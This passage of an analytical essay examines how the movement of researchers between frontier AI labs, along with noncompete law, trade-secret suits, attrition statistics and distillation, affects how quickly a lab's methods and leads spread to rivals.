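Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, may be an example of a stronger case against an employer, though it concerns hardware rather than model training. Apple alleges that an engineer named Liu kept a company laptop, found he could still access Apple's storage after leaving, and downloaded dozens of files. It also alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president, helped arrange interviews where candidates were asked to bring "Actual parts" for a show and tell, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret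 lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI says it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", Fortune (2026) reports.

If that is true, OpenAI asked for confidential material, which xAI could not show OpenAI had done. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made the same distinction in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said that hiring hundreds of Apple's people is legal in California, but that using documents they took would be a problem for OpenAI.

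Apple has also gained more access to its opponent's records than xAI did. In October a judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents quickly, after finding Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken" (Law360, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). Later that month OpenAI had to hand over more information about how it recruits (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). OpenAI has in turn alleged that one of its former employees took files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

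A pretraining researcher has no parts to bring, so the equivalent would be a recruiter's message asking for a rival's training code. A careful company's lawyers would make sure nobody sent such a message.

### Noncompetes outside California

No national ban on noncompetes protects American researchers. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in April 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down that August before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The commission still challenges individual noncompetes it considers unfair, but otherwise each state sets its own rules.

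Washington State matters most to AI after California, because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. It allows noncompetes for people who earn more than a threshold, about $127,000 in 2026, which any AI researcher would easily pass. In March 2026 it passed a law that voids noncompetes from 30 June 2027. Until then, a researcher in Seattle can be much less free to join a competitor than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

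In Britain a noncompete is valid if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information, and is no broader than reasonable. British employers also use garden leave, during which the employee can't start elsewhere because they are still employed. The effect is similar for the old employer, but the employee is paid throughout, which isn't guaranteed under a noncompete.

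London-based DeepMind has used both. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes months-long restrictions for people who worked on important projects such as Gemini, and a full year of paid leave for some senior researchers. One former employee asked who would want to sign somebody who could only start in a year, and added, "That's forever in AI." Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

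The complaints became public when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and noncompetes. De Freitas was recruiting for a competitor, and some of those people were asking him for jobs, so he had an interest in making DeepMind's contracts look bad. But the restrictions are real and can affect even the most famous staff. John Jumper reportedly has to wait a year before starting at Anthropic.

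Some researchers in London have considered moving to California to escape their noncompetes, according to TechRepublic. California's Senate Bill 699 might help them, since it applies no matter where they signed the contract. But a British court could still enforce the contract against a person or property in Britain. Garden leave is harder to escape because it runs while the person is still employed. A researcher who hopes to return to London, or who has unpaid bonuses from DeepMind, may decide that challenging the contract isn't worth it.

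In 2023 Britain's Conservative government said it would limit noncompetes to three months, but it never passed the law. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper whose options included a time limit, a ban for people below a certain salary, and a complete ban. A ban based on salary would not help AI researchers, who would earn far more than any plausible threshold. A three-month limit would matter a great deal to them, but DeepMind might respond by relying more on garden leave, which a limit on noncompetes would not necessarily cover.

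### What six or twelve months does to a secret

Making a departing researcher wait before joining a rival protects what the researcher knows only until rivals work it out themselves. Suppose that would take them four months. The new employer would gain up to four months if the researcher changed jobs immediately, but nothing if the researcher had to wait six months. When leads last only a few months, a six-month wait would cover most of what a typical departing researcher knows, and another six months would often protect very little.

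Waiting twelve months instead of six matters for the secrets that last longest. OpenAI kept o1 quiet for ten months. Someone who left at the start of that period and waited six months before joining a rival could still have given the rival a four-month head start, which a twelve-month wait would have removed. Some secrets also last much longer than average. If half of a lab's remaining secrets become known elsewhere every six months, a researcher who leaves with 20 still has ten useful ones after six months and five after a year. Those five are probably the ones that competitors find hardest to discover, such as a trick that works only on large models.

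Secret methods also become less useful as better ones appear. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the field would need about 40% less compute for the same results after six months and 65% less after twelve. The newcomer's ideas might still add to these savings, or better ones might have replaced them. If AI systems are now speeding up research, both figures could be too low, and a six-month wait may make the newcomer's knowledge as outdated as a year's wait used to.

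A researcher who has learned to tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one keeps that skill through a year at home, though it becomes less current. The compute used in the biggest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so it would roughly double in six months. The researcher would return to unfamiliar problems, but so few people have run anything close to that size that a rival would probably still want them. DeepMind's restrictions therefore delay the use of a researcher's skill but may destroy most of the value of their secrets. Californian law, by contrast, lets the skill move at once and forbids the use of the secrets, but a lab can rarely tell whether a former employee has obeyed.

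DeepMind gets less protection from its London contracts than it would if everyone who knew its secrets worked there, because Google also employs AI researchers in California. In the earlier illustration, an idea that 50 people know takes about ten months to leak on average. If all 50 worked in London and had to wait a year before joining a competitor, it would take about 22 months. If 25 of them worked in California and didn't have to wait, it would take about 14 months, so the lab would get only about a third of the extra delay.

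## How often researchers change labs, and for what

The earlier illustration of how long a secret lasts assumed that 5% of the people who know it join a rival each year. Labs don't publish their own figures, but two firms have estimated job changes from public information such as LinkedIn profiles. Their estimates suggest that 5% is about right for Anthropic and probably too low for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

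### Zeki's count of 20,900 people

The most detailed count comes from Zeki Data, a British data company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. Zeki's main measure is the arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired divided by the number who left over the same period.

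In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. About 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the count went straight to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Zeki's figures have several weaknesses. Public profiles miss some people, and a DeepMind researcher on garden leave may still appear online as an employee. The last quarter wasn't over when Zeki collected the data. The 2023 figure may also be a poor baseline, because Google merged its Google Brain team into DeepMind that April, and Zeki may have counted the transferred staff as arrivals. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so it may miss some of the most famous departures.

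DeepMind probably has more specialists in language models and related systems than it did a year ago, although Zeki reports a "net loss" in that area. Zeki calls it a loss because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. The newcomers may know less than the people they replaced.

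### Why a fast-growing lab looks loyal

The ratio of arrivals to departures depends as much on how fast a lab is growing as on how well it keeps its staff. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 staff and lose 100. One hires 200 people and has a ratio of 2. The other hires 1,600 and has a ratio of 16, although its staff were just as likely to leave.

The ratio equals roughly 1 + growth/attrition, where attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year, so we can estimate attrition by dividing a lab's growth rate by its ratio minus one. Zeki puts yearly growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. Dividing these by 21, 4.7 and 1 gives attrition of about 7%, 21% and 27%. Anthropic still looks best, but its attrition is about a third of OpenAI's, a smaller gap than a reader would infer by treating the ratios as a measure of loyalty.

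These are only rough estimates because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods. The growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 or, for DeepMind, part of 2026. DeepMind's estimate is especially fragile. At a ratio of 2, attrition equals growth, so if DeepMind was growing by only 10% a year in the summer of 2026, its attrition was also 10%.

Very fast growth also makes attrition look low for a while. After a year at 152% growth, about 60% of Anthropic's research and engineering staff would have worked there for less than a year. Few people leave a job that soon, particularly if they would forfeit shares.

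We can check these figures against an earlier estimate. SignalFire (2025), a report by an American venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to find what share of employees were still at each company two years after joining. If we assume that the same share left each year, we can convert its results into a yearly departure rate.

| Lab | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth (Zeki) | Implied attrition | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied yearly loss |
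|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 21% | 67% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | 27% | 27% | 78% | 12% |
| Meta | 3 | no figure | unknown | 64% | 20% |

The two methods give similar figures for OpenAI and Anthropic but different ones for DeepMind, perhaps because more people have left since SignalFire's report, or because 27% is too high. SignalFire counted all employees, including salespeople and office staff. Its figure for Meta covers the whole company because Meta's AI group has no separate LinkedIn page.

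SignalFire has also published hires-to-exits ratios, which are far lower than Zeki's. OODA Loop, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, gives 2.68 for engineers at Anthropic in 2025, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Combining the 2.68 with Zeki's growth rate would imply that Anthropic loses about 90% of its staff every year, which is implausible when 80% of its recruits stay for two years. SignalFire and Zeki must be counting different jobs or different periods, so it isn't safe to compare their ratios.

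SignalFire's most quoted finding was that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for the labs' sizes. If it only counted moves, and DeepMind had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, each DeepMind engineer was less than three times as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer was to move to DeepMind. Even so, Anthropic had many more of its rivals' former staff to learn from than they had of Anthropic's.

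These estimates can replace the invented 5% in the earlier illustration, which also assumed a 50% chance that a leaver's new lab would use the idea. If DeepMind loses 12% to 27% of its staff a year and 60% of those leavers join close competitors, an idea known to 50 people would leak in about three to seven months on average, assuming nobody had to wait before starting the new job. If 7% of Anthropic's staff left each year and the same share of leavers joined competitors, it would take about eleven months.

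### Meta's offers in 2025

OpenAI was already paying heavily to keep people before Meta began its hiring campaign. By mid-2025 some of its top researchers earned more than $10 million a year. To stop staff from joining Sutskever's company, SSI, it had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). It still lost 20 people to Thinking Machines, the start-up of its former technology chief Mira Murati, before she announced the company in February 2025.

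Meta's offers were much larger. It hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Apple declined to match the offer, which was more than it paid any of its top leaders except the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited researchers at home and sometimes brought homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta also hired Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

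Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 moves between seven frontier labs that the press reported from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. All three researchers in OpenAI's Zurich office moved to Meta. Software compiled the list, and it covers only people well known enough to make the news. Most of the staff in Zeki's count could change jobs without press coverage. The list is therefore a better guide to the timing of Meta's hiring campaign than to the number of people who moved.

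Anthropic lost few people to Meta and did not raise pay to keep its staff. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei knew many employees who had turned down Meta's offers, including some who "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He told all staff that the company would not "compromise our compensation principles" by responding to individual offers, according to Entrepreneur's *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. He thought it would be unfair to pay someone more than an equally good colleague just because Meta had approached them.

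Refusing to match offers also gives staff less reason to seek them, but this works only if most staff would rather stay for other reasons. Amodei wanted to present Anthropic as a place people don't leave, but SignalFire's and Zeki's figures both support him.

The people who refused Meta's offers may not have given up much money. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion when Meta was making the offers, and it completed a record stock market listing in November 2026. Those who held Anthropic shares had a large financial reason to stay.

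Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later. Axios reported in August 2026 that several of Meta's other prized recruits had soon left, some for OpenAI.

### Thinking Machines and the return to OpenAI

Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025 but still lost founders in the months that followed. Tulloch left late that year. In January 2026 three more of its early leaders, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, which said it had been arranging this for several weeks. Another researcher followed them within days.

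Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, suggest several reasons for the departures. A new lab can give its founders shares that might one day be worth billions, but it can't pay as many people in cash as Google or Meta. Those companies can also let researchers turn shares into cash within months. A new lab may also struggle to buy enough chips, because the large labs order so many that Nvidia serves them first. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff thought the departures were mainly about money, with people "being offered insane packages to return".

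Thinking Machines had published several papers and posts on training methods, but having public work to show evidently wasn't enough to keep these people. The same former researcher thought OpenAI may have seen a chance to make it harder for Thinking Machines to raise money, since investors dislike founders leaving. If so, a rival may hire someone partly to hurt their employer, and could be willing to pay more than their knowledge is worth to it.

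Some of the people who went back to OpenAI left again. Zoph left in June and became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind in August, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). He had worked for three competing labs in eight months, and had earlier spent six years at Google Brain, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* (2026). Metz moved to Meta the same week, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in July and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves later AI.

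Moves like these make leaks hard to trace. If Google adopted a method that both OpenAI and Thinking Machines had been using, an outsider could hardly tell which of them Zoph had learned it from, or whether Google had found it without his help.

### Google's losses in 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet 钛媒体. The next month, Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI, and Jumper that he was moving to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's first day and that it had taken ten years.

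Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, soon followed him to Anthropic. Zeki found that by August, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind.

On 5 August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him. The same day, Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become its chairman. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* describes Discovery Loop as an independent public benefit corporation that will try to speed up scientific discoveries. Google is investing in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, will provide computing power for at least the first year, SynBioBeta reports.

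Google may gain from helping the four founders, even though it has lost their work. If Dean was going to leave anyway, Google was probably better off with a share in his company than with him at OpenAI. The founders can still use what they know, but their company does not yet sell a competing model. Google could lose that protection if a rival bought the company or hired its staff.

Others have left Google for start-ups without such an arrangement. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Tim Rocktäschel co-founded Recursive Superintelligence and told reporters that a start-up has "much less bureaucracy and politics".

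Meanwhile, at least eleven senior managers and project leaders left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026, according to another Chinese report, 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). Three of them had run Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, and joined Meta. They could tell Meta a lot about how OpenAI builds and pays for computing power, which a rival might value even if none of them knew how to train a model.

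### Moves to Chinese labs

A few researchers have moved from American labs to Chinese ones. In 2025 Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. In November 2026 reports emerged that Wang Ruochen had left OpenAI and returned to China. Wang had led development of ChatGPT's voice feature and worked on OpenAI's base models. 凤凰网科技's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed rumour that he will also join Tencent.

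There is little evidence of a mass return to China, although such moves attract attention. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers who had grown up in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at a leading AI conference that year. They used undergraduate degrees as a rough guide to where the researchers came from. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

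That is less than 2% a year going to China, but the sample is limited evidence about people with frontier secrets. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 were professors and only 41 worked for companies. A few people can also matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Yang had done his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, so his success is better evidence of the value of American research training than of a leak from a frontier lab. Yao's move is more relevant to leaks because he went directly from OpenAI to a competitor.

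Sheehan and Zhuang also suspect that more of China's talented researchers now stay in the country from the start. These researchers have no American lab's secrets to bring back, but they could help Chinese labs discover the same ideas independently.

### What it takes to keep someone

DeepMind has used bonuses to slow departures. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), engineers described large cash and share awards for some staff and an earlier round of raises when Meta was recruiting, but they didn't think this was enough. One had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, and several were frustrated that Google had fallen behind in coding. Others wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A bonus would not have addressed the objection of Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over Google's agreement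 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's ratio worsened while the lab was tightening its publication rules. But many other things were going wrong there at the same time.

Meta's counter-offers to engineers who resign are a useful test of the theory that an employer should outbid its rivals. Meta previously made none. In 2026 it cut 10% of its staff, moved many engineers into labelling data for AI, and then found that people it valued were leaving. It began offering senior engineers extra shares to stay. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, spoke to seven people at this level and found offers worth $400,000 to more than $1 million, spread over several years. The largest went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI.

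Three engineers with offers from Anthropic each got a counter-offer of more than $1 million. Two refused it. The third accepted, but left for Anthropic a month later and lost the shares in the counter-offer. Another engineer was so eager to leave that they were ready to take lower pay at Google. When Meta made a counter-offer, the engineer showed it to Google. Google then raised its bid above Meta's, and Meta failed to keep the engineer.

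These are a handful of stories from engineers who had reason to be unhappy with Meta, and Gergely probably heard less from people who took the shares and stayed. The engineers also earned far less than the researchers Meta had recruited the year before. But the stories show that waiting until someone resigns can be expensive. By then the person has met the new team and may prefer to work there, so the old employer has to offer more than it would have needed to a few months earlier.

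Besides money, the researchers who spoke to Axios cared about influence over what their lab builds and the freedom to choose their technical approach. Some were in a hurry to move because they expected AI to take over more of their work and leave them with less bargaining power.

A researcher may also leave a lab quickly because it isn't a good fit. Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist, joined OpenAI in mid-2026 and announced in early November, after about five months there, that he was leaving to explore new directions.

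Anthropic's appeal to recruits who want shares before a listing is unlikely to last, because the company has now gone public. Existing staff may also find it easier to leave once they can sell their shares, particularly those who came for the money. Amodei was already worried about such recruits by August, according to a person who spoke to Axios. Zeki's ratio of 22 is from 2025, so it doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff will do after the listing.

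## How much a departing researcher's knowledge is worth to a rival

Zeki's and SignalFire's figures show how often researchers change labs. Whether a move shortens the old lab's lead depends on how much the newcomer's knowledge improves the new lab's models. Nobody has measured that directly, but researchers have estimated how much improvements in methods matter compared with computing power, and how far an insider's knowledge is ahead of an outsider's.

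### Better methods or more computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether the leading developers rely on private techniques or simply train larger models. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

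log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + remainder

The odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The period term measures progress shared by the whole field. The company term measures a developer's lasting advantage over small developers using the same compute, and the remainder is specific to one model. Using ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so we can convert every other effect into an equivalent amount of compute.

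Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 improved models as much as using 7.5 times more compute would have. All of that progress had arrived by the first half of 2024. Methods may have stopped spreading once the leading labs stopped publishing, or the study may have missed later progress because it excluded reasoning models such as o1. Many of the best new ideas were going into those models, but Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute such models use while answering.

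Some companies also had large advantages of their own. DeepSeek got 2.3 times more from its compute than small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times more. Microsoft is best known for small models trained partly on text generated by larger ones, so some of its advantage may come from this process, called distillation.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. They based this figure on the best model from the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and estimated how much each factor contributed to each model's score. Compute accounted for 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times more compute than Llama 2 70B, which alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed. Shared progress and OpenAI's own advantage added a little, but GPT-4.5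 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, and this cancelled out those gains. OpenAI has never published the model's size, so its compute is an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues excluded all models whose sizes were estimated this way, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier.

They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. If so, one leaked method should matter less than a large order of chips. For example, the hypothetical "second pass" trick cuts the compute needed for training by a quarter, which is equivalent to having a third more compute. By their equation, that would raise a score of 84.6% to about 85.8%. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a rival would get the same benefit from roughly two months of ordinary growth. A new hire who brought five tricks of that size could save the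 rival about eleven months, if the savings multiplied and the rival didn't already have any of them.

The 80–90% figure for compute applies to the improvement from the best model of 2023 to the best model of 2025, not to the gap between labs today. If two labs have the same number of chips, any gap between them comes from methods, data and skill. Leaks could therefore matter a great deal between labs of similar size, where most of the job changes happen.

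It is hard to tell from the data how much those labs' methods differ. Across all 809 models, the estimates imply that OpenAI got about twice as much from its compute as Meta did. When the same analysis is limited to the largest models from the major developers, it implies about 30 times as much. Depending on which estimate is closer to the truth, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta could have taught Meta anything from a useful amount to an enormous amount.

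### Forty-fold differences inside one company

Models from the same company also differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times more efficient than one at the 10th. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the difference was 186-fold.

Some of the remainder has nothing to do with skill. A company may build one model for coding and another for general knowledge, and only the second will do well on MMLU-Pro. Some of it may be luck, or mistakes that the team found too late. But a lab also learns between models. The equation gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so any later discovery ends up in the remainder.

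How much a departing researcher's knowledge is worth to a rival depends on why the lab's best model was better. If the lab can't reliably repeat that result, someone who leaves probably can't repeat it elsewhere either. If the model was better because of a discovery, knowing that discovery could be worth more to a rival than knowing several years of the lab's older methods.

The study also can't detect leaks, because it counts an idea that every lab uses as shared progress, whether the idea spread through a paper, a new employee or several independent discoveries. It counts some valuable knowledge as compute, too. OpenAI could train GPT-4.5 only because its staff learned to keep a run going across several clusters of chips. A rival with as many chips might be unable to use them all in one run until it hired people who had done it before, and the equation would count their contribution as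 a larger training run.

### What 2.5 months of foresight means

In May 2026, Buck guessed that a normal employee's access inside a lab would be about as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that revealed everything Buck would otherwise know 2.5 months later.

Buck asked AI company staff, and their median answer was similar. The comparison is between an insider and a well-connected outsider who already hears plenty of gossip. An insider's view would presumably be worth more to somebody who only reads the news.

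Buck ranked knowledge of safety work and company attitudes highest. Insiders know how labs train a model's character, which problems keep coming up, and how the people in charge react to bad news. Knowledge of what unreleased models can do came second, and its value has fallen because companies now release models soon after finishing them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public but still published test results about a month after staff began using the model. Algorithms and model designs came last. Buck doubts that the labs have many important secrets of this kind, because open-weight models stay close behind despite having less compute and worse data.

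A rival lab would rank these almost in reverse. It would gain little from knowing how Anthropic's managers behave under pressure, but a lot from knowing the exact schedule for the second pass. But the rival's own researchers know far more about training than Buck does, so a newcomer has less to teach them. The value to a rival could be well above or below 2.5 months.

One reader who replied to the estimate argued that access to a lab's information is less useful than being able to run experiments there and question the people who ran earlier ones. A researcher who resigns loses both abilities the same day. Another reader pointed out that insiders who are sure they have the secret to something may ignore outside work on it, so a new employee could bring the old lab's blind spots along with its methods.

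A third reader rejected the evidence from open-weight models. This reader argued that their developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and are more likely to let test questions slip into the training data, so the models are further behind on everything else. Buck accepts that developers probably trained many open models on the outputs of closed ones, which makes the developers' methods look better than they are. The third reader still agreed that labs have few secrets that matter, and thought the closed labs lead mostly because they have more compute.

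In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, JS Denain of Epoch AI also doubted that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing some specific thing that should make them much more alarmed than outsiders. He added that he couldn't be sure, since a pretraining team, for example, might be finding efficiency gains that nobody outside would see until they appeared in a finished model.

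Buck expects the insider's advantage to shrink for a while, as competition speeds up releases, and then perhaps grow much larger. If AI systems put one company well ahead, it could hold back its best model, and its staff might gossip less with friends at other labs. Companies are also selling more finished products, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the model underneath. And each month would bring more progress. If research ran three times faster, 2.5 months of foresight would cover as much progress as 7.5 months does today. Staff at a lab that also doubled its delay before releasing anything would be fifteen months ahead of outsiders at today's pace, so one resignation would do far more damage than it does now.

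### How labs with a tenth of the chips keep up

Chinese companies are a useful comparison because most have much less compute than American frontier labs, and few researchers from those labs have joined them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered whether such companies could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other people's, or training on a stronger model's outputs.

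A lab with few chips probably can't keep up through invention alone. It has a strong reason to look for ways to use less computing power, and DeepSeek has found some clever ones. But testing ideas also takes chips, and the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. The richest labs can also pay for the best people. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

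Copying helps large and small labs alike, because they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Economists have estimated that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2–3%. That benefit is substantial, but much smaller than that of a tenfold increase in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If they had learned what works from leaks, they could have skipped many of those experiments.

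Epoch AI has measured how far behind several groups of models are. Its general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Comparison | Months behind | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models against closed ones, all abilities | 3 | October 2025 |
| The same | 4 | Since January 2026 |
| The same, furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 | September 2026 |
| The same, hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 | October 2026 |
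| Chinese models against American ones, all abilities | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the general gap between open-weight models and the frontier had widened slightly since October 2025. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months.

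The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Since January 2026, open models have been four months or 8 index points behind the frontier. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Either lag is small for companies with so little compute.

The leading American companies were closer together. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were all within about 4 points of each other, or three to four months of progress at the same rate. These companies constantly hire each other's staff. Chinese companies rarely get anyone from an American frontier lab, and have been about seven months behind on average. If job changes explained the whole difference between those two gaps, they would be worth three or four months to the American labs. The real value is probably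 lower, because the Chinese companies also have fewer chips. However, Chinese companies may be making up for the lack of insiders by distilling American models, which the American labs don't need to do.

### Catching up without hiring anyone

Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without knowing how the other lab produced it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University. Epoch AI identifies the three as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

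MiniMax's share was at least 10 million exchanges, which might come to 100 billion tokens, the chunks of text that models process. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to teach much smaller models to reason like its R1 model. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Small models can't learn everything a larger model can do, and they tend to do worse outside the tasks they were trained on.

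Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a lab's compute go several times further, though probably not ten times. That would still make it the most valuable of the three methods for a lab with few chips. Epoch AI also mentions attempts to identify a model's teacher from the words the model overuses. These suggest that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to training on those of Google's. But similar tests have led people to suspect that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so Epoch AI isn't sure how seriously to take them.

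*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have exaggerated the importance of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. In this view, distilling from a frontier model is a good way to get a model started on reasoning, but it is far from the main reason for Chinese progress, which would continue without it. Nathan Lambert has similarly argued that to reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so the developer still needs to build the tasks and run the training.

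Distillation is also only one of several ways Chinese labs benefit from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and would be relatively easy to restrict.

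Open models and papers are more useful to rivals than a model's answers. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, study the model's design, train it further and read the company's account of how it was built. Moonshot came to use DeepSeek's architecture this way. This access gives a company less need to hire a former DeepSeek employee, although the employee would also know what DeepSeek tried and left out of the report.

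### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI's o1 is a good case for comparing these routes because it was a major advance with a known starting point. OpenAI had the method, then called Q*, by November 2023, when only the name leaked to the press. It released the first two versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 in December.

| Model | Developer | Release | Epoch Capabilities Index |
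|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 142.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 142.2 |

Differences of less than a point mean little here, so Anthropic matched the full o1 after about ten weeks. Google passed it after three and a half months, and DeepSeek's updated model matched it after five months. Epoch AI estimates that the original R1, which DeepSeek had released in January, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative.

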